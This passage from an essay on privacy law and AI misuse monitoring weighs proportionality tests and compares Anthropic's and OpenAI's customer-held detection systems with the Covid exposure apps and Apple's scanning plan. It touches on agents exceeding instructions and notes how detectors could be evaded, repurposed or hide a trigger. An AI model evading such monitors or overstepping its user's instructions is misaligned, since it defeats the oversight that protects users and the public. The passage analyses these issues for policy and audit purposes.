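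Alexy accepts that privacy and safety have no natural common unit. He argues that judges can still compare how much each matters under the constitution, and that they must give reasons others can examine. He also thinks that interference with a right becomes harder to justify as it becomes more extreme, until almost no reason is enough. This gives privacy some protection, but the kind of danger Bostrom describes could still justify an extreme interference.

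Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any law that limits a right to be proportionate and also to respect the "essence" of that right. If a measure destroys the essence, a court does not weigh its benefits.

The Court of Justice used this rule in 2015 in a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it had found that the retention directive left the essence intact because companies did not keep the content. Russian law required messaging companies to store all users' messages and gave the security services general access to them without adequate safeguards. In February 2024, in *Podchasov v. Russia*,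 the European Court of Human Rights found that this access also impaired the essence of the right.

Courts have rarely found that a law breaks the essence rule, so its boundaries are uncertain. A record of every place a woman has visited may reveal more about her than her messages, yet European judges have protected the content of messages more strongly. The rule could also forbid the only measure that could prevent an enormous number of deaths. Its defenders have to accept that consequence or define the essence narrowly enough to avoid it.

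### The American approach

American judges start with a different question, whether the government has carried out a search at all, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. If the government hasn't, the amendment requires no justification. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people can't reasonably expect privacy in their bank records or the telephone numbers they dial, because they have given this information to a company. This third-party doctrine could exempt much AI monitoring from the amendment, since chatbot users give every message to a company.

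The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police carry out a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a mobile phone company, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. To identify a bank robber from Google's records, the police had used a geofence warrant, which is a warrant for data on whose phones were in a certain area at a certain time. The case involved only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), but six of the nine justices held that obtaining it was also a search.

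Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A later court could apply the same reasoning to chatbots, which many people now use as routinely as cellphones. The majority did not decide whether the geofence warrant in the case was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. It is therefore still uncertain how freely police may search everyone in an area to find one suspect.

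The US government can sometimes search people without a warrant or any individual suspicion if it has a "special need" beyond ordinary crime control. In 1989 the Supreme Court used this reasoning to allow drug and alcohol tests of railway workers after serious accidents. In 2001 it rejected a public hospital's programme that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police, because the immediate purpose was to collect evidence for the police. A law that made AI companies scan for dangerous users and report them to the police could fail for the same reason.

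Special-needs cases involve balancing, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that a reasonable search need not be the least intrusive one. The European necessity test is therefore stricter. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government and those acting for it, so it does not apply to a company that scans conversations on its own initiative.

### Canada's findings on OpenAI

Canadian privacy law applies a form of the proportionality test directly to companies. In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists the test's factors: how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a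 legitimate need, whether the practice meets that need, whether a less invasive method would work at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits.

The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but objected to how OpenAI had collected text from the internet. The company had not excluded social media or websites for children, so its training data included medical details and people's opinions about one another. OpenAI argued that current techniques could not produce a highly capable model less intrusively. It cited a Google model trained with a strong mathematical privacy guarantee, which performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

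But OpenAI had also told the regulators about a new filter that masks names, telephone numbers and other details before training. OpenAI said that, after some tuning, the filter found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information in a standard test. The regulators concluded that a less invasive method would have been available for the older models "with innovation and forethought". That reasoning is open to question, because a tool that exists in 2026 may not have been practical in 2022. Still, the regulators' conclusion means that a company can't treat its current methods as the only possible ones.

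The regulators reached a different result on users' conversations. OpenAI had used only a small share of them for training, separated them from users' accounts, removed some identifying details and let account holders opt out. The regulators found the remaining loss of privacy proportionate to the benefits. But a practice can pass a proportionality test and still break the law for lack of consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because many users didn't know that human trainers might read their conversations.

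The regulators also disagreed about whether OpenAI's changes were enough, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for text taken from the internet. Quebec found the problems with consent and retention unresolved.

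The investigation concerned training, not safety monitoring. The regulators encouraged OpenAI to have "robust measures" against misuse of ChatGPT but did not say how much scanning this would justify. The same questions would apply to monitoring. OpenAI would have to explain, for example, why it needs to keep conversations if software could find dangerous users without a stored copy.

### Three measures put to the test

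The same steps give very different results for data-centre reporting, the scanning of all chats and the wearable monitor from Bostrom's thought experiment. In this hypothetical comparison, a law requires each measure, each is meant to prevent mass deaths, and the evidence for each gets Alexy's lowest score. The scores for lost privacy are judgments that a court might not share.

| Measure | Loss of privacy | Privacy | Safety | Result on balance |
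|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre reporting | Light | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 | Passes |
| Scanning of all chats | Moderate | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 | Stalemate |
| Wearable monitor | Serious | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 | Fails |

*Data-centre reporting* can pass with weak evidence because it interferes only lightly with anyone's rights. It is suitable as long as dangerous training needs large data centres, and it is hard to think of a less intrusive way to find them. A court might still remove parts of it, since a regulator that needs to know how many chips a company has doesn't necessarily need the names of everyone who rents one. Recording what those customers do with the chips could turn a light interference into a moderate one, and the score would then be a stalemate too.

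*Scanning all chats* is the closest case. The Florida referrals suggest that scanning can identify some people who threaten others, so it would probably pass the suitability test. To pass the necessity test, the government would have to show that safer models, narrower scanning or quicker deletion would not protect people as well. The balance depends on how seriously scanning interferes with privacy when software reads everything and human reviewers read very little. If judges called the interference serious, privacy would score 8 and the law would fail. If better evidence made the safety claim plausible, safety would score 8, and the law would pass if they called the interference moderate. OpenAI's unpublished figures on human review and unfounded referrals could therefore help settle the legal question.

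Such a law would also come close to compromising the essence of the right, because it would make companies examine the content of everyone's conversations on the state's behalf. The authorities would not have general access to those conversations if companies reported only a few credible threats, but they probably would if officials could search the conversations directly.

The wearable monitor fails the proportionality test before a court weighs its benefits against the loss of privacy. Its supporters can't show that less intrusive measures would fail against a weapon nobody has identified. Bostrom's argument for building the system early also conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, which requires a threat that is genuine and at least foreseeable. A possible future invention would hardly meet that standard. Continuous recording of private speech would also be very hard to reconcile with the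 essence of the right to privacy, even if software blurred faces and discarded almost all the audio.

The hard case arises if someone really has discovered an easy way to destroy a city and only universal monitoring can stop people from using it. The safety claim would then be reliable, and the score would be 16 to 8 in favour of the monitor. The essence rule in EU law would still prohibit it. The European Convention on Human Rights is more flexible. Article 15 allows a state to suspend some rights, including privacy but not the ban on torture, in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, so the suspension has to end when the emergency does. But the discovery could not be undone, and a government could argue every year that the emergency continued.

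## Detecting misuse without reading or keeping conversations

Whether a safety measure passes the necessity step depends partly on what engineers can build. If software could catch dangerous users without anyone reading or keeping their conversations, a court would have little reason to accept a system that required reading and keeping them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic built systems that come fairly close to doing this, but only for organizations. They did so only after a dispute about how long an AI company may keep what its business customers type.

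### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many regulated firms, such as banks, want zero data retention, under which the AI provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but can't compare it with earlier ones. Like the man in the earlier example who asked ChatGPT about a car park, a hacker could then escape notice by spreading an attack over a week of questions that a security tester might also ask.

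On 9 June Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic has since applied the rule to newer versions of both models, most recently in November.

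Anthropic later explained its reasons in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and some attackers use credentials stolen from a legitimate customer. If a thief uses a bank employee's login, every request seems to come from the bank, and only a change in the pattern of requests reveals the theft.

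This is a good argument for keeping something, but it doesn't establish how much. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never claimed 30 days was the exact period detection required. A longer period mainly slows attackers down. Suppose software can recognize an attack only when five of its steps are on record at once. With 30 days of records, an attacker who waits eight days between steps never has more than four on record, but needs 72 days to complete ten steps. With seven days of records, the attacker would need to wait only two days between steps and could finish in 18 days. Software could also keep a short note about each suspicious request and delete the text, although an investigator would then have less evidence to check.

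Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes an Anthropic report that predicted the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. Many regulated firms accepted the security argument but still found the models difficult to use, because if Anthropic held their data, they would have to notify their own customers and change contracts.

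### OpenAI and Anthropic offer alternatives

Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, 71 days after Anthropic's rule took effect. The system looks for patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention. Axios contrasted it with Anthropic's policy in the headline *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to start the rollout and share a technical white paper in September.

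On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets business customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. The company had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

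Both systems are now in use, though customers need approval for either. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic opened a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November. The temporary zero-retention offer continues and now includes Fable 5.2. OpenAI's rollout began in September, according to a Russian news article, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). By 23 November, OpenAI's published data rules for developers listed Private Safety Processing as an option and cited an appendix of the white paper, so the company has evidently written it.

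### How the two systems work

Suppose a thief uses a bank employee's login to plan a cyberattack with Claude over two weeks. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the prompts and answers are stored in the bank's own cloud account and encrypted with the bank's keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It can also detect an AI agent that goes beyond its user's instructions, for instance by breaking into a database. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

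When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case". This contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts, but none of their text. The bank's security staff look up the transcripts, decide whether an attack is under way, and report back to Anthropic. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the transcripts.

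OpenAI's system would handle the same thief similarly. The bank can store the conversations itself, and in August OpenAI said it was also developing an option to store them on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the bank's keys. Software compares related requests and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. The bank receives the full alert and can investigate with its own records.

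| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations stay | The customer's cloud account | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What software examines | Stored traffic over a rolling period | Related requests, compared with one another |
| What the AI company learns | That there is an alert, with some details about the case | The alert's category and severity |
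| Who reads a flagged conversation | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| How a customer can dispute an alert | It reviews the transcripts and reports back | It can appeal and choose what to show OpenAI |

A customer who appeals to OpenAI may have to give up some of the privacy that the system protects. OpenAI knows only that an alert concerned, for example, a severe cyber risk, so the customer may have to show it the conversation to prove that the work was legitimate.

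OpenAI's rules also allow exceptions to zero data retention. By notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI can make a model ineligible and keep that customer's conversations in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, where staff may not read them unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also let staff read conversations that its software has flagged. It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic can likewise change or withdraw its temporary zero-retention offer.

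### What customers have to take on trust

A bank can check some of these promises itself. It knows where its storage is and who has the keys, and its audit log should show when software opened a record. But it can't tell from its own log whether another copy exists elsewhere, or whether an alert gives the AI company more information than it should. Outsiders have only the companies' descriptions of these points.

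They also have little evidence about how well the systems work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. Neither company's announcement included a detection rate. Anthropic could readily publish an error rate, because customers tell it what they found when they checked an alert. This rate would be easier to obtain than the outcome of a police referral, though a customer might be slow to admit that its own staff had misused the model.

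Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives customers "complete privacy", the same as zero data retention. At most, this is true of their privacy from Anthropic. The provider's safety rules don't require anyone to keep a record under ordinary zero data retention, but Metz reports that customers using Mythos or Fable under the new system must keep their conversations for 30 days. A hacker might steal those records, or a court might order the customer to hand them over. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), similarly said that OpenAI's system moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer instead of removing it.

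The bank's employees may therefore gain little. If an employee uses Claude at work to draft a complaint about her manager, a stranger at Anthropic is less likely to read it, but her employer now owns the record and has the key. Both companies designed their systems around the bank's privacy rather than its employees' privacy.

### What the dispute says about necessity

Anthropic announced a less intrusive method 84 days after its retention rule took effect and released an early version after about five and a half months. Customer-controlled storage and encryption keys already existed, so the method didn't need a scientific breakthrough. The commercial pressure was new, because customers with bargaining power objected and a rival offered them an alternative. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and most of its revenue comes from businesses, according to a CNBC report cited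 in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

This doesn't prove the June rule was unnecessary, because a measure fails the necessity step only if the gentler method works as well, and nobody outside the companies has shown that it does. Anthropic's investigators might recognize a new type of attack that a bank's staff would dismiss. They could also compare transcripts from several customers, which no single bank can do.

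But Anthropic's temporary offer weakens its case for a strict rule. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use very capable models without the 30-day record that Anthropic considered necessary for detecting sophisticated misuse. It may have decided it could trust a few well-known firms for a few months. That would be reasonable, although it kept data partly because of credentials stolen from legitimate firms.

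A government that wants to monitor everyone should have to explain what engineers could build given six months and a strong reason to try. Anthropic's customers got a better design because they could refuse to use its models, but most people who depend on a monitored service have much less leverage.

### What individual users get

Individual users get neither system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's plan left data settings unchanged for ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro users, who never had zero data retention. Anthropic says its June rule did not affect Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, because it already kept those conversations. A reviewer can still read these users' conversations, which may lead to a police referral.

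The difference in bargaining power explains part of this, but there is also a technical problem, because both designs rely on a customer who can investigate the user. A bank can check whether one of its employees, or a thief with an employee's login, is planning an attack. If a man plans a murder at home, he is both the user and the customer, and an alert that goes only to him is useless. A criminal gang could also set up a company and receive its own alerts. The AI company could then close the account based on the alert's category, but it would have no text to give the police.

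A version for individuals would need somebody else to receive serious alerts. For example, a user's conversations could stay encrypted until software found several strong signs of danger and an independent body then approved their release. Users could learn afterwards that someone had read their conversations, unless telling them would endanger a victim. This would still be universal monitoring, but strangers would read the conversations of far fewer innocent people.

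### Cars that warn the driver and nobody else

The EU requires new cars to have a drowsiness warning, which relies on a system that monitors drivers without reporting them. The same law, Regulation 2019/2144, also requires a distraction warning, which usually relies on a camera that follows the driver's eyes. The drowsiness requirement has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024, and the distraction requirement since July 2026.

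Article 6 of the regulation requires the data to stay inside a "closed-loop system". The warning systems may not continuously record the driver or keep any data they don't need for their purpose, and they must delete the data immediately after processing. No third party may ever have access to the data, so a system can warn a driver who looks at her phone but may not report her to her insurer or the police.

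This protects privacy much better than either AI company's design, and it also preserves solitude as defined here, since the machine can't report what it detects. But it works because a tired driver doesn't want to crash, so warning her is enough. Someone planning an attack would ignore the warning, and software that deleted everything immediately couldn't detect an attack spread over two weeks. The car is a good model for preventing accidents with AI, such as by warning a user that an agent is about to delete the wrong files, but a poor one for catching people who mean harm.

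The regulation's privacy rule also covers only the warning systems that the regulation requires. A carmaker can install cameras for other purposes under general data protection law. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private videos from customers' cars with one another.

### Phones that kept their own contact records

Apple and Google faced a problem closer to the AI companies' in 2020, when health officials wanted to warn people who had been near a Covid-19 patient. The two companies built an exposure notification system that official health apps could use:

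1. Each phone broadcast a random code by Bluetooth and changed it every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for about two weeks.
3. If the owner of a phone tested positive, she could agree to upload the keys from which her phone had generated its codes.
4. Other phones downloaded the keys, checked them against their stored codes, and warned their owners of a match.

Each phone did the checking itself, so the health service never received a list of whom the patient had met. Unlike Singapore's TraceTogether, the system gave officials no such list for the police to request.

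The best evidence that the system worked comes from England and Wales. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Chris Wymant and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months, when about 16.5 million people, or 28 per cent of the population, used it regularly and it sent about 1.7 million notifications. Roughly 6 per cent of the people notified went on to test positive, similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers. The researchers estimated that the app had prevented about 284,000 infections using a model, and about 594,000 using a comparison of areas with higher and lower use.

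Neither estimate comes from a randomized experiment, and the large gap between them shows how uncertain the benefit is. People who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, although the researchers tried to allow for differences between areas. The system could also judge distance badly. When Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell tested phones on a Dublin tram, the Swiss and German apps' settings produced no alerts. The Italian settings flagged half of the close contacts, but also half of the people who had not been close.

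Still, a system that revealed very little probably prevented several hundred thousand infections. Because of its privacy protections, officials couldn't use the app to map how the virus spread. In April 2021 the British government tried to expand the app with an update that would ask infected users to upload a list of places where they had checked in. Apple and Google blocked the update because their terms prohibited health apps from collecting location data. Their decision protected users' privacy, but two American companies had overruled an elected government on a matter of public health.

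### The objection from "Bugs in Our Pockets"

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for images of child sexual abuse on people's phones. Before a photo went to Apple's cloud storage, the phone would compare the photo's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive images. Apple could see the matching photos only after about 30 matches, and an employee would then check them. Apple presented this as a way to find criminals without looking through everybody's photos.

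Fourteen computer security experts, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, criticized the idea that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Their main objection was that the same software could search for other things. Someone could add the fingerprint of a banned political cartoon to the list, and the phone's owner would not know. They also warned that criminals could alter images to avoid a match, and that someone could cause false alarms by creating harmless-looking images that matched the list.

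Apple had tried to answer the concern about new targets by promising to use only fingerprints that at least two child safety organizations in different countries had supplied. It said it would send the same list to every phone, let outsiders check that it had done so, and refuse government demands to add other material. But outsiders who confirmed that every phone had the same list still couldn't tell what was on it, since a fingerprint can't be turned back into a picture, and a new law might force Apple to break its promise to refuse. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The following year its head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

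The objection is weaker against the AI companies' designs in one respect. Apple's plan would have put a scanner on a device that people regarded as their own, whereas a prompt to Claude or ChatGPT already goes to a company's computers, where software checks it for misuse. Compared with Anthropic's June rule, the new systems let fewer people see the text.

That advantage could shrink. OpenAI is testing Private Inference, which hides a customer's prompts from the company even while the model is answering them. It is part of the same package as Private Safety Processing. If a customer used both, nobody at OpenAI could read the conversation, and only the safety software could report on it. That software would then be much more like the scanner on Apple's phones.

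The objection is stronger in another respect, because Apple's software needed the fingerprint of a particular picture, while a language model can search for a topic or an opinion without having the exact text in advance. An AI company could turn a search for people planning cyberattacks into a search for people planning a labor strike by changing the software's instructions or retraining it. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, whoever holds the key, because the software has to read the text to do its job.

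A brief alert would not protect the user either. If the category is "planning a strike", the alert reveals what the user is planning even if it quotes none of the conversation. Customers might notice a new category among their Safety Cases, but only if the software sent the alert to them as well as to the AI company. A customer could also misuse the system more simply, because it has the key and 30 days of its employees' conversations, and could run any search it liked without the AI company's help.

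### What an outside audit could check

An auditor would first need to know which software is running. Some computer chips can create a sealed area of memory and sign a statement identifying the program inside it, a process called remote attestation. A customer could set its key service to release the decryption key only to a program that an auditor had approved. If the AI company changed the program, the signed statement would no longer match, and the new version could not read anything until an auditor had examined and approved it. Apple already does something similar for requests that Siri sends to its cloud. Phones refuse to send data to a server unless its software appears in a public log.

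*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Private Inference uses attested hardware. OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing did not mention attestation, but Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, discusses attestation as a safeguard in the summary of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He lists software updates and appeals among the challenges for such systems.

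Attestation identifies a program but doesn't explain what it looks for. With a list of instructions, an auditor could read them. With a trained AI model, the auditor would have to test its behaviour, for instance by giving it thousands of invented conversations about strikes, abortion or criticism of the government and checking that none caused an alert. If *n* randomly chosen conversations of this kind produce no alerts, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true alert rate is below about

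3/*n*.

With 3,000 conversations, that is 0.1 per cent. Software that just met this standard could still flag 1,000 of every million such conversations, so a large service would need a much larger test. Random tests would also probably miss a model that somebody had secretly trained to react to one person's name. To reduce that risk, the auditor would need to inspect how the company trained the model and check where its alerts go.

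The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from sealed areas on recent Intel and AMD chips, using equipment that cost less than US$1,000. The people with physical access are usually the cloud company's own staff, which is a problem if the purpose is to avoid having to trust the provider. An auditor would therefore have to check the building's security as well as the code.

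Inspection also finds accidental flaws. In 2021 AppCensus, an outside research company, discovered that Android phones were writing exposure notification codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. The published design was sound, but the software on millions of phones did not fully follow it. Google later fixed the problem.

An audit before launch is not enough if the company can change the software the next day. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to new cars, already requires carmakers to manage and document software updates, and an update that affects an approved system may need new approval from the authority. AI companies would find such a rule harder to follow, because they have to adjust their detectors quickly when attackers change methods. A regulator could let them change how the software detects a danger it is already approved to look for, with an audit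 soon afterwards, but require approval before it looks for a new kind of danger.

A large bank might negotiate such a right of approval by controlling when its key is released. Individual users could not realistically examine every update, so a regulator or another independent body would have to do it for them. That body would need the power to stop an update and independence from any government that might want to add a new target.

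## Expiry dates and what happened when they came due

An auditor can check what a monitoring system looks for, but elected politicians decide whether to keep it, and they often have little reason to reopen that question. A sunset clause forces them to, because it ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. People who propose monitoring sometimes offer such a clause as reassurance, and several well-known powers have now reached their expiry dates.

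### How a sunset clause works

A surveillance law with no expiry date stays in force until legislators vote to repeal it. In the United States that takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters need the same votes to keep it, and opponents can end it by winning in one chamber. Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact*, which defends sunset clauses in laws that authorize war, points out that a sunset is not a repeal. A repeal removes a law at once, while a sunset makes legislators review it later, when they can renew or change it.

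The people who draft the clause have several choices to make:

- *The date*: how long does the power last, and how long can each renewal last?
- *The vote*: who has to approve a renewal, and do they vote on it separately or as part of a larger bill?
- *The evidence*: what must the government publish before the vote?
- *Data and cases*: do officials delete what they have collected, and can they go on using the power in investigations that are already open?
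- *Equipment*: does anyone remove the cameras or software?

Frequent votes give opponents more chances to end a power. If a legislature renews a power with probability *r* each time, the power survives *n* votes with probability *r*ⁿ, assuming the votes are independent. At *r* = 0.9, a power that needs renewal every two years has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 66 per cent if it needs renewal every five years. But frequent votes may also become routine. If that raises *r* to 0.99, the power with two-year renewals has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 20 years.

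These are the results for five temporary powers:

| Power | First expiry date | What happened | What continued after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 (US business records) | End of 2005 | Several renewals, a major reform in 2015, a final lapse in 2020 | Use in older investigations |
| Section 702 (US foreign intelligence) | End of 2012 | Renewals in 2012, 2018 and 2024, then a lapse in June 2026 | Collection, until March 2027 |
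| EU permission to scan messages | August 2024 | An extension, a lapse in April 2026, then a narrower version until April 2028 | – |
| French algorithmic video surveillance | March 2025 | Judges struck down an extension, and the government sought another | The cameras |
| UK Coronavirus Act | March 2022 | Most temporary powers ended on time or early | Video links in courts |

### Telephone records under Section 215

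Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Walker (2003) reported in *Sunrise, Sunset* that Republicans led by Senator Orrin Hatch were already trying to repeal the expiry clauses. That attempt failed, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent.

Section 215 was one of the two that kept an end date. It let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism and espionage investigations with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. In 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that the section also covered the records of nearly everyone's telephone calls, and the National Security Agency (NSA) then collected them in bulk. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, while the public and many of its members did not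 know about the bulk programme.

After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined classified evidence of what the programme had achieved. In January 2014 the board reported finding no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the programme, and recommended ending it.

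Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. A day or so after that date, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under the section. Telephone companies then kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected with a specific number or other search term. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the expiry date, the dispute would probably have gone on for years and Congress might have left the programme intact.

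That is plausible, since two years had passed between the leaks and the reform. But Section 215 had already come up for renewal several times without any change to the bulk programme. Legislators needed the leak and the board's report to know what they were renewing. A federal appeals court had also ruled in May 2015 that the section did not authorize bulk collection, so the programme was at legal risk anyway.

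In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had gathered under the replacement system because some companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive, and it shut the system down in 2019. The oversight board later found that the system had cost about $100 million. Section 215 itself expired on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, but the Senate did not pass its amended version until May. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a final text.

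Even then, the FBI could use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before the lapse or that concerned offences committed before it. An investigation of a terrorist group can stay open for decades, so the exception could last that long too. For new investigations, the FBI went back to an older power that covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies.

### Section 702 and the lapse that changed little

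Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the messages and calls of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), the agencies have nearly 350,000 targets a year. Some targets communicate with Americans, whose side of the conversation is stored in the agencies' database too. For almost two decades, members of both parties have wanted to require court approval before officials search that database for an American's communications. Intelligence officials say this would make the surveillance less effective and endanger national security.

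Each deadline has given these members a chance to demand changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that every renewal since 2008 has set a new expiry date, and that Congress has made most of its changes to Section 702 through renewals. The last renewal ran until 20 April 2026.

In the days before that deadline, the House of Representatives rejected a five-year renewal with some reforms and blocked an 18-month renewal without any. It then agreed to extend Section 702 to 30 April, according to Kim's *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (2026). Congress later added 45 days. The House also passed a renewal until 2029 that would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans, but the bill included an unrelated ban on a digital dollar. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to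 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Six days later the House failed to pass another short extension and left for recess, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

Collection continued the next day. The surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time, and had reportedly done so in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, existing orders stay in force until they expire. Companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can still compel them to cooperate. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026).

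The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants stronger limits on the programme, had predicted this. Before the lapse, it accused supporters of Section 702 of claiming that surveillance would "go dark" to push through a renewal without reforms. According to Banner and Backbone, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse.

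The practical deadline is 17 March 2027, when the court's current approval runs out, nine months after the date in the statute. After that, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, which would be a large change.

The administration has asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to restore it before the newly elected Congress meets, Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Warner thinks it can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Reform groups object to using the annual defence bill because members would have no separate vote on requiring a warrant. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress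 had not settled the question by 18 November.

Members of Congress also lack some of the evidence they need. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an undisclosed ruling in which the surveillance court reportedly criticized agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without recording each use as a search. If so, the official number of searches is too low, and the FBI's claim that over 99 per cent of its searches follow the rules does not cover the unrecorded ones.

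### Scanning messages in the European Union

European law protects the confidentiality of private messages, including from the company that carries them. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception, Regulation 2021/1232, which lets messaging and email companies voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. It was meant to last three years while the EU agreed on permanent rules. The negotiations took longer, and in 2024 the EU extended the exception to 3 April 2026.

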